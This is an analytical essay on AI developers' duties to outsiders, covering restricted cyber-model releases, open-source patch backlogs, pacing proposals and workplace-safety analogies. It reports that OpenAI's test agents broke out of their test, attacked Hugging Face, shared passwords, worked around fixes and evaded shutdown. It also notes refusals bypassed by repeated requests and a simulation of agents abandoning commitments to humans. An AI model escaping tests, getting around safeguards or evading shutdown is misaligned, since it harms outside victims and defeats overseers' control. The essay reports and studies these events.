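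Some useful safety work doesn't depend on what rivals do. In October 2026 Anthropic finished an automated system for finding ways around its filters against biological weapons, almost three months ahead of schedule, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The system was meant to match the hundreds of outsiders who had looked for such weaknesses in return for rewards. Anthropic both set this goal and judged whether it had been met. If Anthropic shared the method, other developers could test their own filters in the same way.

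### The 2026 proposals to slow down together

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed a way for the industry to slow down without leaving the most careful company behind. He called on companies to admit embedded evaluators, outside specialists with access similar to an employee's. Democratic governments and the industry would then jointly govern the pace of AI development, and the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Amodei considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

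Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he agreed with the need to pace development and pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. AI company employees also supported pacing in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, though it does not bind their employers.

Embedded evaluators could make a joint slowdown easier to verify, though they would not slow anyone down by themselves. A company that has promised to restrain itself if its rivals do the same needs to know what those rivals are doing. Evaluators with good access to several companies could tell it, if those companies let them report what they find.

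Amodei writes that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. He adds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement signed by six technology companies in late September, recommended similar steps for the industry. He also outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would set speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and would control the pace of the most advanced development more generally. A law could bind competitors who would never volunteer, although one country's law would not bind developers everywhere.

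Meanwhile, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR, one of the organisations that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, studied the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The study began before Amodei's proposal and is separate from the embedded evaluators, but it gives some idea of what those evaluators could contribute.

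In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic removed a lot of material from METR's work before publication. McCandlish said that revealing what was driving the acceleration would expose commercial secrets and could help other developers speed up. That concern is reasonable, but the removals mean that a rival deciding whether to slow down cannot fully check the findings.

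*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the American securities regulator on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated research. One way to meet the threshold, as Anthropic defines it, is for AI progress to double in speed, so that two years' normal progress happens in one, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. If better methods and more computing power together normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the speed would produce a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. It does not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, meets the threshold, though it calls that assessment uncertain.

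This threshold also defines the "highly capable" models covered by Anthropic's promises to delay. One of those promises covers models that Anthropic is about to develop as well as those it already has, so the promises could soon apply. But Anthropic would have to delay only if it had clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor with one has contained the risk. Otherwise, its policy lets it decide whether to delay.

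## Restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview and the repair of other firms' software

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software that the company did not plan to release it to the public. Anthropic gave it first to organisations that run or maintain important software, so that they could repair their flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic was paying to strengthen other organisations' defences, much as some mining companies pay to spray their neighbours' houses against malaria.

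### Who received the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations got access to the model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using it and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and companies everywhere build it into their products.

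In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They included suppliers of power, water and health care, which had been scarce in the first group. Anthropic looked for organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if attacked successfully. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In October it began moving members into a wider scheme that has three levels of access for security professionals and also covers its newer models.

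### Why defenders get the model first

A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker do something its makers did not intend, such as read private files or take over the computer. A model that can find such mistakes is useful to both attackers and defenders. But an attacker needs only one flaw that still works, while a defender has to find the flaw, confirm that it is real, write a repair (a patch), release it and get users to install it.

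If everyone received the model on the same day, attackers could exploit many flaws before defenders had repaired them. Early access gives defenders a head start, which lasts until attackers can use a similar model without effective safeguards. Attackers can then exploit any flaws that users have not patched, so the value of the head start depends on how many repairs reach users in time.

Attackers could have exploited some of the flaws for decades. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use it to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to the machine. Mythos Preview found another flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Maintainers have since patched both.

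A later model may also find flaws that an earlier one missed. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Defenders may therefore have to search the same code again whenever models improve substantially.

### How many flaws maintainers have repaired

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's first update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic withholds most details of the partners' flaws to give users time to install patches. The figures for open-source software are more complete. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the early counts of reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) gives the later ones.

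| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number still unpatched tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The true backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are wrong or concern flaws that maintainers see no need to fix, and Anthropic may have missed some patches. But users remain exposed to a patched flaw until they install the patch.

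There is also a delay before maintainers hear of flaws. Anthropic pays six security firms to check the flaws its models find. By November these firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers by this route. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report all the confirmed flaws.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked the public records about five months into the programme. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and maintainers rated 51.3% that way, so the backlog may be less dangerous than Anthropic's early announcements suggested. In 18 cases, somebody had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patches at the time, while its detailed ledger showed 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities,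 but anyone can check his figures against Anthropic's records.

The security writer Bruce Schneier is more dismissive: in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* he calls the launch a fantastic public relations move and objects that Anthropic expects people to trust claims it will not document. Anthropic has a good reason for some of this secrecy, since publishing a flaw before users can patch it would help attackers. In the meantime it publishes a hash of each finding, which is a code computed from the details. Outsiders can later use the hash to confirm that Anthropic did not alter the details, but not to judge whether the flaw was serious.

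### Maintainers without enough time

Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. They were already dealing with many poor AI-generated reports from other people. Volunteer maintainers are unpaid even when they handle correct reports, and the time they spend checking false ones is wasted.

Anthropic has tried to reduce this burden. According to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a human researcher has generally confirmed each reported flaw, and the report includes a draft patch if Anthropic's tools produced one. Anthropic also tries to agree on a manageable pace with the maintainers before it sends many reports to one project. But by November, 3,225 of its 5,087 reports had gone to maintainers without the outside firms' check. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked reports, but Anthropic does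 not say how many.

Businesses have repaired their code much faster than open-source maintainers have. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for business customers, they used it with a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. By November, open-source maintainers had patched less than a third of that number from the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard. The two sets of flaws may differ in difficulty, but Anthropic attributes much of the gap to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Paying maintainers for their time might therefore protect more people than searching for more flaws.

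### How long the repair window lasts

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated how quickly open-weight models catch up on cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier models whose developers kept the parameters private.

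AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also ran longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step break-in to a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in these attacks as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI estimates an overall lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

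A window of four months would be too short for the normal repair process. Anthropic follows the convention that whoever finds a flaw keeps the details private for 90 days or, if the maintainer releases a patch sooner, until about 45 days after the patch. If the patch comes just before the 90 days are up, users have until about day 135, or four and a half months, to install it. A four-month window could therefore close before users had patched even a flaw that Mythos Preview found on its first day. A seven-month window would leave about two and a half months for finding and confirming flaws.

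If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would match it between August and November 2026, but AISI warns against this kind of projection. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April, were some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen, and the July results cannot show whether open-weight models will catch up as quickly this time. AISI also considers its long simulations weaker evidence than its short tasks, partly because it has fewer of them. Its test setup probably understated the open-weight models' ability slightly.

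AISI and its American counterpart later tested another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3. It beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, The Decoder reports. This suggests that the window lasted longer than the shortest estimates, although the leading models had also improved since April. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. The time for repairs could end sooner if a rival released such a model with weak safeguards. Anthropic said in May that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

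### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

Anthropic at first held back all of Mythos Preview, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely in September 2026 and restricted only its most advanced cyber features. Astra is the first model that OpenAI rates "Critical" for cyber ability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI gave the advanced features to a small group of testers first and planned to extend access through Daybreak, its programme for defenders.

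OpenAI's approach lets the public use Astra's other abilities sooner, but it makes safety depend more on the model's safeguards, which can also obstruct defenders. OpenAI warned that the safeguards might block legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access. Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends for most defenders, removes some filters from its general models. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security research. In OpenAI's own test, a Red model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, complied with 95% of requests for advanced attack techniques. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5%, or 2% with Blue access. Blue is therefore little help to a security team that needs to test whether an attack would work. OpenAI checks applicants'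 identities, monitors how they use the models and requires them to accept legal conditions.

On the day it released Astra, OpenAI committed $1 billion to help defenders who lack money and staff. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to water and electricity suppliers, local governments, small banks, charities and open-source maintainers, starting in the United States. Approved users already belonged to 2,000 organisations and workspaces.

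A smaller part of Daybreak, called Patch the Planet, pays for some of the work that Anthropic mostly leaves to maintainers when it reports flaws. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits check possible flaws, then write and test patches before offering them to open-source projects. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports 1,885 possible flaws in 65 projects and 661 patches, of which maintainers have accepted 458. That is about seven accepted patches per project, compared with fewer than one per project on Anthropic's November dashboard. The comparison is rough because OpenAI concentrated on fewer projects and may have chosen ones whose maintainers respond quickly, but it fits the evidence that maintainers mainly lack time.

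### Adapting to a capability that spreads

Two years before Mythos Preview, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argued that controlling AI models would not be enough. As training becomes cheaper, more developers can build a model of any given ability, and some will release it without safeguards. Controls also block useful work. The paper therefore recommended more effort on adaptation, which means reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread.

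They divide the path to harm into steps. A developer builds a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Adaptation can interrupt any of the last three steps. Against an attack on a power grid, for example, it could take these forms:

- **Avoidance** makes attackers less likely to try, for example through international agreements to find and prosecute them.
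- **Defence** makes an attempt less likely to succeed, for example by patching the grid's software.
- **Remedy** limits the damage from a successful attack, for example with backup power for hospitals, fast repairs and compensation.

Glasswing and Daybreak combine restricted access with defence, both of which Bernardi and colleagues had recommended. They thought the best models' lead over widely available ones could favour defenders, provided defenders found and fixed flaws faster than attackers could exploit them.

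Events have supported the argument about safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. The hope that defenders could use the lead has been only partly fulfilled so far. Defenders can now find flaws very quickly, but open-source maintainers cannot repair them nearly as fast. The published counts measure repairs, so they do not show whether attacks have become rarer or less damaging.

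Remedy has received less attention. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with technical help, which helped them repair their systems while the water kept running. Neither company's programme, as announced, compensates people who lose money or essential services in an attack.

### Who chooses whom to protect

Anthropic, a private company, chooses which organisations get early access. It favours software that many people depend on, which is a sensible way to use limited places. A patch to a common program also protects everyone who installs it, including organisations that never applied. But such a patch does little for a small town's waterworks with an old control system that nobody else uses.

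Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The roughly 200 organisations then in Glasswing were at most about one in a thousand of them. Admitting many more would have increased the risk of misuse, so Anthropic had to choose whom to admit. It could share that choice with others, and has suggested that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually run such work. Until such a body exists, like families living just beyond a mine's spraying zone, people whose suppliers Anthropic leaves out cannot appeal.

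### Commercial advantage

Almost all of Anthropic's original contribution was credit for using its own product, and about 4% was cash. Credits cost a company less than their face value if it normally sells the product at a profit. When the credits run out, Glasswing members pay $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) they send to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it produces. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees defensive security sales as a critical source of revenue.

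In August OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other organisations signed an open letter warning that defenders had little time. They asked AI companies to provide their best models to institutions such as hospitals, and asked governments to help coordinate and fund the work, according to The Irish Times (2026). Donald McFarlane, an adviser to the security firm Xcape, told CPO Magazine that this looked a little like an industry declaring an emergency and then selling governments the solution. He wanted the companies to risk a substantial amount of their own money. OpenAI announced its $1 billion a week after the letter, although much of that is also discounted access to its products.

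A commercial motive does not make the repairs less useful, and it may keep a programme going. Mining companies also gained from spraying. The greater danger is that the help will end while it is still needed. OpenAI aims for defenders to use up the $1 billion in six months, and Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that critical services have long lacked the money, staff and time for security. A water company that comes to rely on Daybreak could then face bills it cannot pay. OpenAI offers verified American government bodies Daybreak Blue at half price, which would reduce the bills for publicly owned utilities that qualify.

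### Whether developers created the need

AI developers did not write most of the flaws their models find, but they have made those flaws easier to exploit. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reasonably warns in *The Defender's Window* that the break-in at Hugging Face showed some of what ordinary attackers will soon be able to do, but his own company's agents carried out that break-in.

Developers can reply that someone else would soon have built such a model anyway. The appearance of GPT-5.5 in the same month as Mythos Preview supports this. Anthropic also says that Mythos Preview's cyber skills come from its general ability to write and reason about code, so a developer could not easily leave them out of a good programming model. As with displacement, the reply is weaker if the leading companies' progress makes their rivals move faster.

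Even if the reply is right, it does not settle who should pay for the repairs. The $4 million that Anthropic donated in April comes to about $790 for each flaw it had reported to open-source maintainers by November. That might pay for about a day of an experienced programmer's time, while Anthropic estimated in May that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. Some of that time would have been spent waiting rather than working. But Anthropic could calculate that average only from flaws already patched, so it probably leaves out many of the hardest ones.

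## How releasing AI differs from running a workplace

The mining and sugar companies that sprayed houses protected people who did not work for them, as did Anthropic's early release of Mythos Preview. In the other five cases, people outside the firm suffered harm or faced a risk of it.

| Case | Who was harmed or protected | How the effect travelled | What the firm controlled | What the firm knew | Who paid |
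|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | Workers and nearby residents (protected) | Mosquitoes flying between houses | Its site and spray teams | Local case counts and mosquito surveys | Mostly the companies, sometimes donors |
| Tuberculosis and HIV | Miners, their families and home communities (harmed) | Shared air, sexual contact and miners' journeys home | Dust, shafts, hostels and clinics | X-rays and medical records of current staff | The companies for treatment and a settlement; families, public clinics and donors for much of the rest |
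| COVID-19 | Workers, households and neighbours (harmed) | Shared air at work and at home | Staffing, spacing and screening at work | That the virus spread easily, and often which staff had it | Households and neighbours, with benefits for some infected workers |
| Hugging Face break-in | Hugging Face and other organisations (harmed) | AI agents using the internet | The test, its safeguards and its monitoring | Warnings from May, but not whom the agents had attacked | The victims for their repairs, OpenAI for its own |
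| Chatbot users | People whom users killed, injured or undressed in pictures (harmed) | Users' actions, and images posted online | The model's replies and users' accounts | Users' messages and requests | Victims and families, unless their lawsuits succeed |
| Commitments that depend on rivals | The public (at risk) | Blocked users switching to another supplier | Its own models | Little about rivals' research | The public for any harm, careful companies for their safeguards |
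| Mythos Preview | Users of repaired software (protected) | Patches that users install | Access to the model | Flaws that attackers might not have found | Anthropic, its partners and volunteer maintainers |

An employer controls a place where people spend part of their day, while a developer controls a product. How much control the developer keeps depends on where the model runs. In internal testing, the developer runs the model for its own purposes, as OpenAI did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. With a hosted model, such as ChatGPT or Grok, customers send requests over the internet to computers that the developer owns or rents. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can run it themselves.

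| | Internal testing | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer can see | Whatever it records and checks | Users' messages and the model's replies | Almost nothing once a copy runs elsewhere |
| Whether it can improve the safeguards | At any time | At any time, for all users at once | Only in new versions, which users can ignore |
| Whether it can withdraw the model | Yes, if it finds every running copy | Yes, within hours | No |

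### Exposure and consent

Neither the family downwind of the mine's waste heap nor the third parties an AI model puts at risk agreed to that risk, but an employer can usually identify its neighbours. The Maragra sugar estate knew which houses stood in its spraying zone, and the researchers who tested a wall lining near Obuasi asked every household for written consent. An AI developer cannot ask everyone whom a future user might deceive or attack, so any consent on the public's behalf would have to come from a government.

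Developers also learn from the harm that outsiders suffer. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes how competition pushes companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to improve their models by releasing them and studying what happens. It argues that somebody suffers whatever harm this public testing reveals. Meat plants also became safer only after their first outbreaks, but they had not chosen to start a pandemic, whereas a developer chooses when to release a model. The developer can learn more before release by testing internally, but this spares outsiders only if the agents stay inside the test.

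### What a firm can see and control

An employer sees little of its workers' lives at home. The South African mines could X-ray a miner every year without learning that his wife in Lesotho had a cough. The developer of a hosted model can see much more of its users' private lives, because some users talk to the model for hours a day about their health, families and grievances.

These records are useful even if nobody reads them at the time. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* that finding misuse afterwards is far easier than building a model that prevents it. A model has to judge each request as it arrives, while an investigator can study hundreds of requests from the same account and may already know about an attack. The risk of prosecution or losing the account may also deter some people. When the paper was written, developers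 had published too little for outsiders to tell how well monitoring worked.

A developer still learns only part of a user's situation from messages. OpenAI could read what the Tumbler Ridge school shooter wrote but could not see the guns in her home, and it failed to keep her from using a second account. When another firm builds a hosted model into its own product, the developer may also know little about the user.

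One reason Justice Corrigan gave in *Kuciemba* against imposing a duty on employers was that they cannot make workers avoid crowds after work. That argument helps the developer of a hosted model very little, because the developer can refuse requests as they come in. It helps an open-weight developer more, but only for what happens after release. That developer had full control of the model when it decided to publish the parameters, much as Victory Woodworks controlled which workers it sent to the building site.

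### Whether a firm can recall the product

Developers can withdraw a hosted model faster than most manufacturers can recall a product. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to switch both models off for all its customers to comply. The Geek's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается* reports that the government gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

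Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, someone had used the technique to find a few minor software flaws that were already public. Anthropic said other available models could find the same flaws without a workaround. Customers began to regain access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions. If Anthropic's account is right, every customer lost access for nearly three weeks because of a small weakness. When a recall is easy, it can be tempting to order one on thin evidence.

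A recall also does not undo harm that has already spread. Closing a meat plant does not cure the workers who caught the virus there, and restricting Grok did not erase the pictures that people had saved. Even in internal testing, OpenAI missed a copy when it shut down its research models.

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in Congress, aimed at models that escape their guardrails or have inadequate ones, as Zvi reports in *AI #179 Part 2*. No such law could enable a developer to switch off copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

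### One flaw in every copy

Safety usually varies from one workplace to the next, as the prevalence of silicosis did across South African mine shafts. But every copy of a given version of a model starts with the same parameters, so a trick that gets around its training on one copy will probably work on others.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 firms run separate workplaces and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year, independently of the rest. About ten fail in an average year, and the number rarely exceeds 20. Now suppose that all 1,000 firms use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that somebody discovers a flaw that makes them all fail. The average is still ten failures a year, but about one year in 100 has 1,000 failures and the others have none.

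Police, insurers and repair crews could cope with ten failures a year much more easily than with 1,000 at once. A shared flaw is also harder to detect from past experience. If workplaces fail independently, one year without failures would be strong evidence that the true risk was below 1%. But a shared model with a 1% yearly risk has a 90% chance (0.99 to the tenth power) of going ten years without a failure.

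Other products can also have the same flaw in every copy. The 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD affected machines wherever people ran that system. Firms that use a model also add their own instructions, filters and tools, so the same flaw may be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. Because users of a hosted model share the same system, its developer can protect them all with one change, while a mine operator has to ventilate each shaft. Copies of an open-weight model keep the flaw until whoever runs them replaces or repairs them.

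### Users who adapt to safeguards

Users can look for ways around a chatbot's safeguards, whereas rock dust in a mine does not adapt to better fans. If a chatbot refuses a request, the user can repeat or rephrase it, claim to be writing a novel or open another account.

Some workplace hazards also adapt to precautions. Many of the mosquitoes around Ghana's gold mines, for example, had become resistant to insecticide. Workers can also make precautions less effective, as when miners in the Thibela trial stopped collecting their pills. People trying to misuse a model differ mainly in how fast they adapt. They can try several approaches in an hour, and once somebody posts a method that works, thousands of others can use it the same day.

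The developer of a hosted model can respond quickly too, because it can study successful attempts and change its filters for everyone, whereas a mine whose insecticide has stopped working needs a different chemical. The developer of an open-weight model can't respond this way, because it can't change the copies users already have. In internal tests, the agents themselves can adapt, as OpenAI's did when they got around the company's fixes.

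### Conduct that spreads among agents

A mosquito carries malaria across a mine's boundary without meaning to, whereas OpenAI's agents looked for a way out of their test and helped one another use it. A human employee could do the same, but would find it much harder to recruit several hundred colleagues within days.

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) uses a simulation to study how bad conduct might take over a group of agents. There are 100 farms, half growing barley and half hops. Each farm is run by an AI agent that follows a short list of written principles. To make beer, the agent must trade with a farm of the other kind. It then decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion.

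Forty farms close in each round. Agents win the replacements in proportion to their investment, and each new farm inherits the winner's principles. An agent that gives less beer to humans can therefore spread its principles to more farms. The agents also revise their principles after every round. OpenAI's language model gpt-6-luna made all the decisions, and Chassang ran the simulation ten times for each set of starting principles.

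| Starting principles | Share of all beer that went to humans |
|---|---|
| Give humans at least half | 13.9% |
| Also refuse to trade with agents that do not promise humans at least 40% | 21.6% |
| Also refuse agents that are not equally selective about their partners | 26.7% |
| Give less and trade more freely when others are not sharing | 33.0% |

These shares cover all 100 rounds. With the first three sets of principles, the share had fallen to about 6% by the last 20 rounds. Most agents changed gradually rather than suddenly becoming selfish. Their promises to humans weakened or gained conditions, and notes about which seeds grew best took up the space.

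A simpler mathematical version shows why refusing to trade with selfish agents may not be enough. Let u be the share of agents that are selfish, and let the others give away a share s of their beer and trade only among themselves. Agents meet at random, so a selfish agent finds a willing partner with probability u and keeps everything. A sharing agent finds one with probability 1 − u and keeps 1 − s of what it makes. The selfish agents expand faster when

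u > (1 − s) × (1 − u), or u > (1 − s)/(2 − s).

If the sharing agents give away half, rare selfish agents die out, but they take over once chance or repeated changes push them past a third of the population. The fourth set of principles did better because it lets sharing agents compete when they are in a minority, but the share going to humans still declined over time.

These results all come from simulation and theory. Chassang assumes that agents can read one another's principles and that humans have no control once the game starts. To save money, he also made farms shut down and principles change unusually fast. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how often real agents would turn against people's interests.

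Chassang also compares the model with the published reports on Hugging Face. Agents there shared discoveries and passwords on their message board, and one passed a mistaken belief about how the scorer worked to a later agent, which accepted it. Another agent called the attack "clearly unethical" and decided not to join. Ideas and methods spread among the agents, but the reports do not show agents making full copies of themselves the way the farms do, so the simulation is at best a loose description of the incident.

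Chassang argues that laboratories that test agents behind weak security teach them to get around safeguards, which harms everyone else, much as doses of antibiotic too weak to stop bacteria favour resistant strains. The analogy is imperfect because resistant bacteria carry their resistance in their genes, while agents in a test leave behind messages and files. Unless the developer trains a model on that material, it can remove much of what the agents learned by finding and deleting the messages and files. Chassang recommends tracking such files and keeping other agents away from them. A company can do this in its own tests, but nobody would hold all the records of open-weight agents running on thousands of separate computers.

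### Whether safety is a property of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor think developers and policymakers expect too much from making the model itself safe. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that tricks someone into opening a link to a harmful page. The email may contain only an urgent deadline and a request to open the page, and the model has no access to the page itself. To refuse every request for a phishing email, a model would also have to refuse to write ordinary emails.

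Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong where the harm would occur, such as in software that scans incoming email. They allow a few exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. Intimate pictures of adults are a harder case, because a model cannot detect whether the person shown has consented. They still consider a blanket refusal to generate nudes worthwhile, since it inconveniences honest users much less than a refusal to write emails would. That reasoning also supports a general ban on undressing real people in images, which X announced only after Grok had made such pictures.

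In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on the study of industrial disasters to argue more broadly that accidents can happen even when every part works as its designers intended. The danger comes from how parts, people and organisations interact. Boeing argued that a flight-control subsystem was safe for its 737 MAX-8 because it had worked in a military tanker. The MAX-8 version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. A model that passes its developer's tests could likewise be dangerous in a product those tests did not cover.

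This makes AI more like a workplace, because engineers developed the idea by studying factories, aircraft and power stations. It also shows why several firms can share responsibility for one accident. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examines 1,331 AI incidents involving children and describes the harm as arising through layers of companies. One firm builds the model and others put it into products that children use.

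The argument from missing context is weaker for long conversations with a hosted chatbot than for single requests. OpenAI had Stein-Erik Soelberg's long conversations with its chatbot, which contained far more evidence of his state of mind than any one message. The argument also has little bearing on the Hugging Face break-in, because no outsider was hiding a purpose from the model. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their case is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to accidents.

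Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some precautions work best in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, so it is a mistake to rule out either. The developer usually has the most options. It can change the training, filter requests and replies, monitor accounts, limit access or decide not to release the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers added filters against weapons-related requests in 2025. A small firm that rents the model can restrict its own product but not other firms' products.

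When a downstream firm adds tools that make a model much more capable, it is best placed to manage at least some of the new risk, according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026). The developer may never have tested the model with those tools, but it can still explain what its own tests covered and what they didn't.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) goes further and proposes that developers supply each model with a safety justification that customers can build on. Makers of safety-critical parts for cars and railways already state the conditions under which a part is safe, but AI customers mostly have to work this out for themselves. A developer's own analysis may not help them much, because it may cover only harms above $1 billion, and a hospital or a bank would find far smaller losses unacceptable.

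In a theoretical model described by its creators in Fast Company Middle East, a developer and a downstream firm that adapts its AI system each choose how much to spend on safety and performance. If a regulator sets a weak safety minimum for the downstream firm alone, the final product can be less safe than with no rule. One possible reason is that the developer does less when it can count on the other firm to meet the minimum. The model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

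### Whom experts hold responsible

Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after reading each other's reasons. For each of 24 risks, the experts rated from 1 to 5 how vulnerable different groups were to it and how responsible those groups were for dealing with it.

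Users and other people affected by AI had median vulnerability scores of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. The other affected people scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility on most risks. Developers of general-purpose models scored 4 or 5 for responsibility and typically 3 or 4 for vulnerability. They were vulnerable mainly because they could face lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 or 5 for responsibility. The experts agreed most about who was extremely vulnerable and least about the groups in the middle.

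For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts estimated, on average, at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths, if companies and governments carried on as usual. These are personal estimates, and there is no record of similar events to check them against.

The responsibility scores are also hard to interpret, because the survey's definition combined how far a group ought to act, how able it is to act, and how far it causes the harm. A group can be able to prevent a harm it did not cause, like the mine that could cheaply drain a municipal ditch it never dug. A developer's high score does not show which of the three the experts had in mind. The survey is better evidence that experts expect developers to act than that developers cause most of the harm.

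Saeri and colleagues note that the same split exists in aviation and nuclear power, where the public is most exposed and engineers, manufacturers and regulators have most of the responsibility. Mandatory standards, inspections and liability give firms in those industries strong reasons to protect the public. Such arrangements are new or missing for AI, so they do little to offset competitive pressure.

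### What companies tell investors

Publicly traded American companies must tell investors about important risks to the business. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used these disclosures to find out which AI-related harms companies treat as their own problem.

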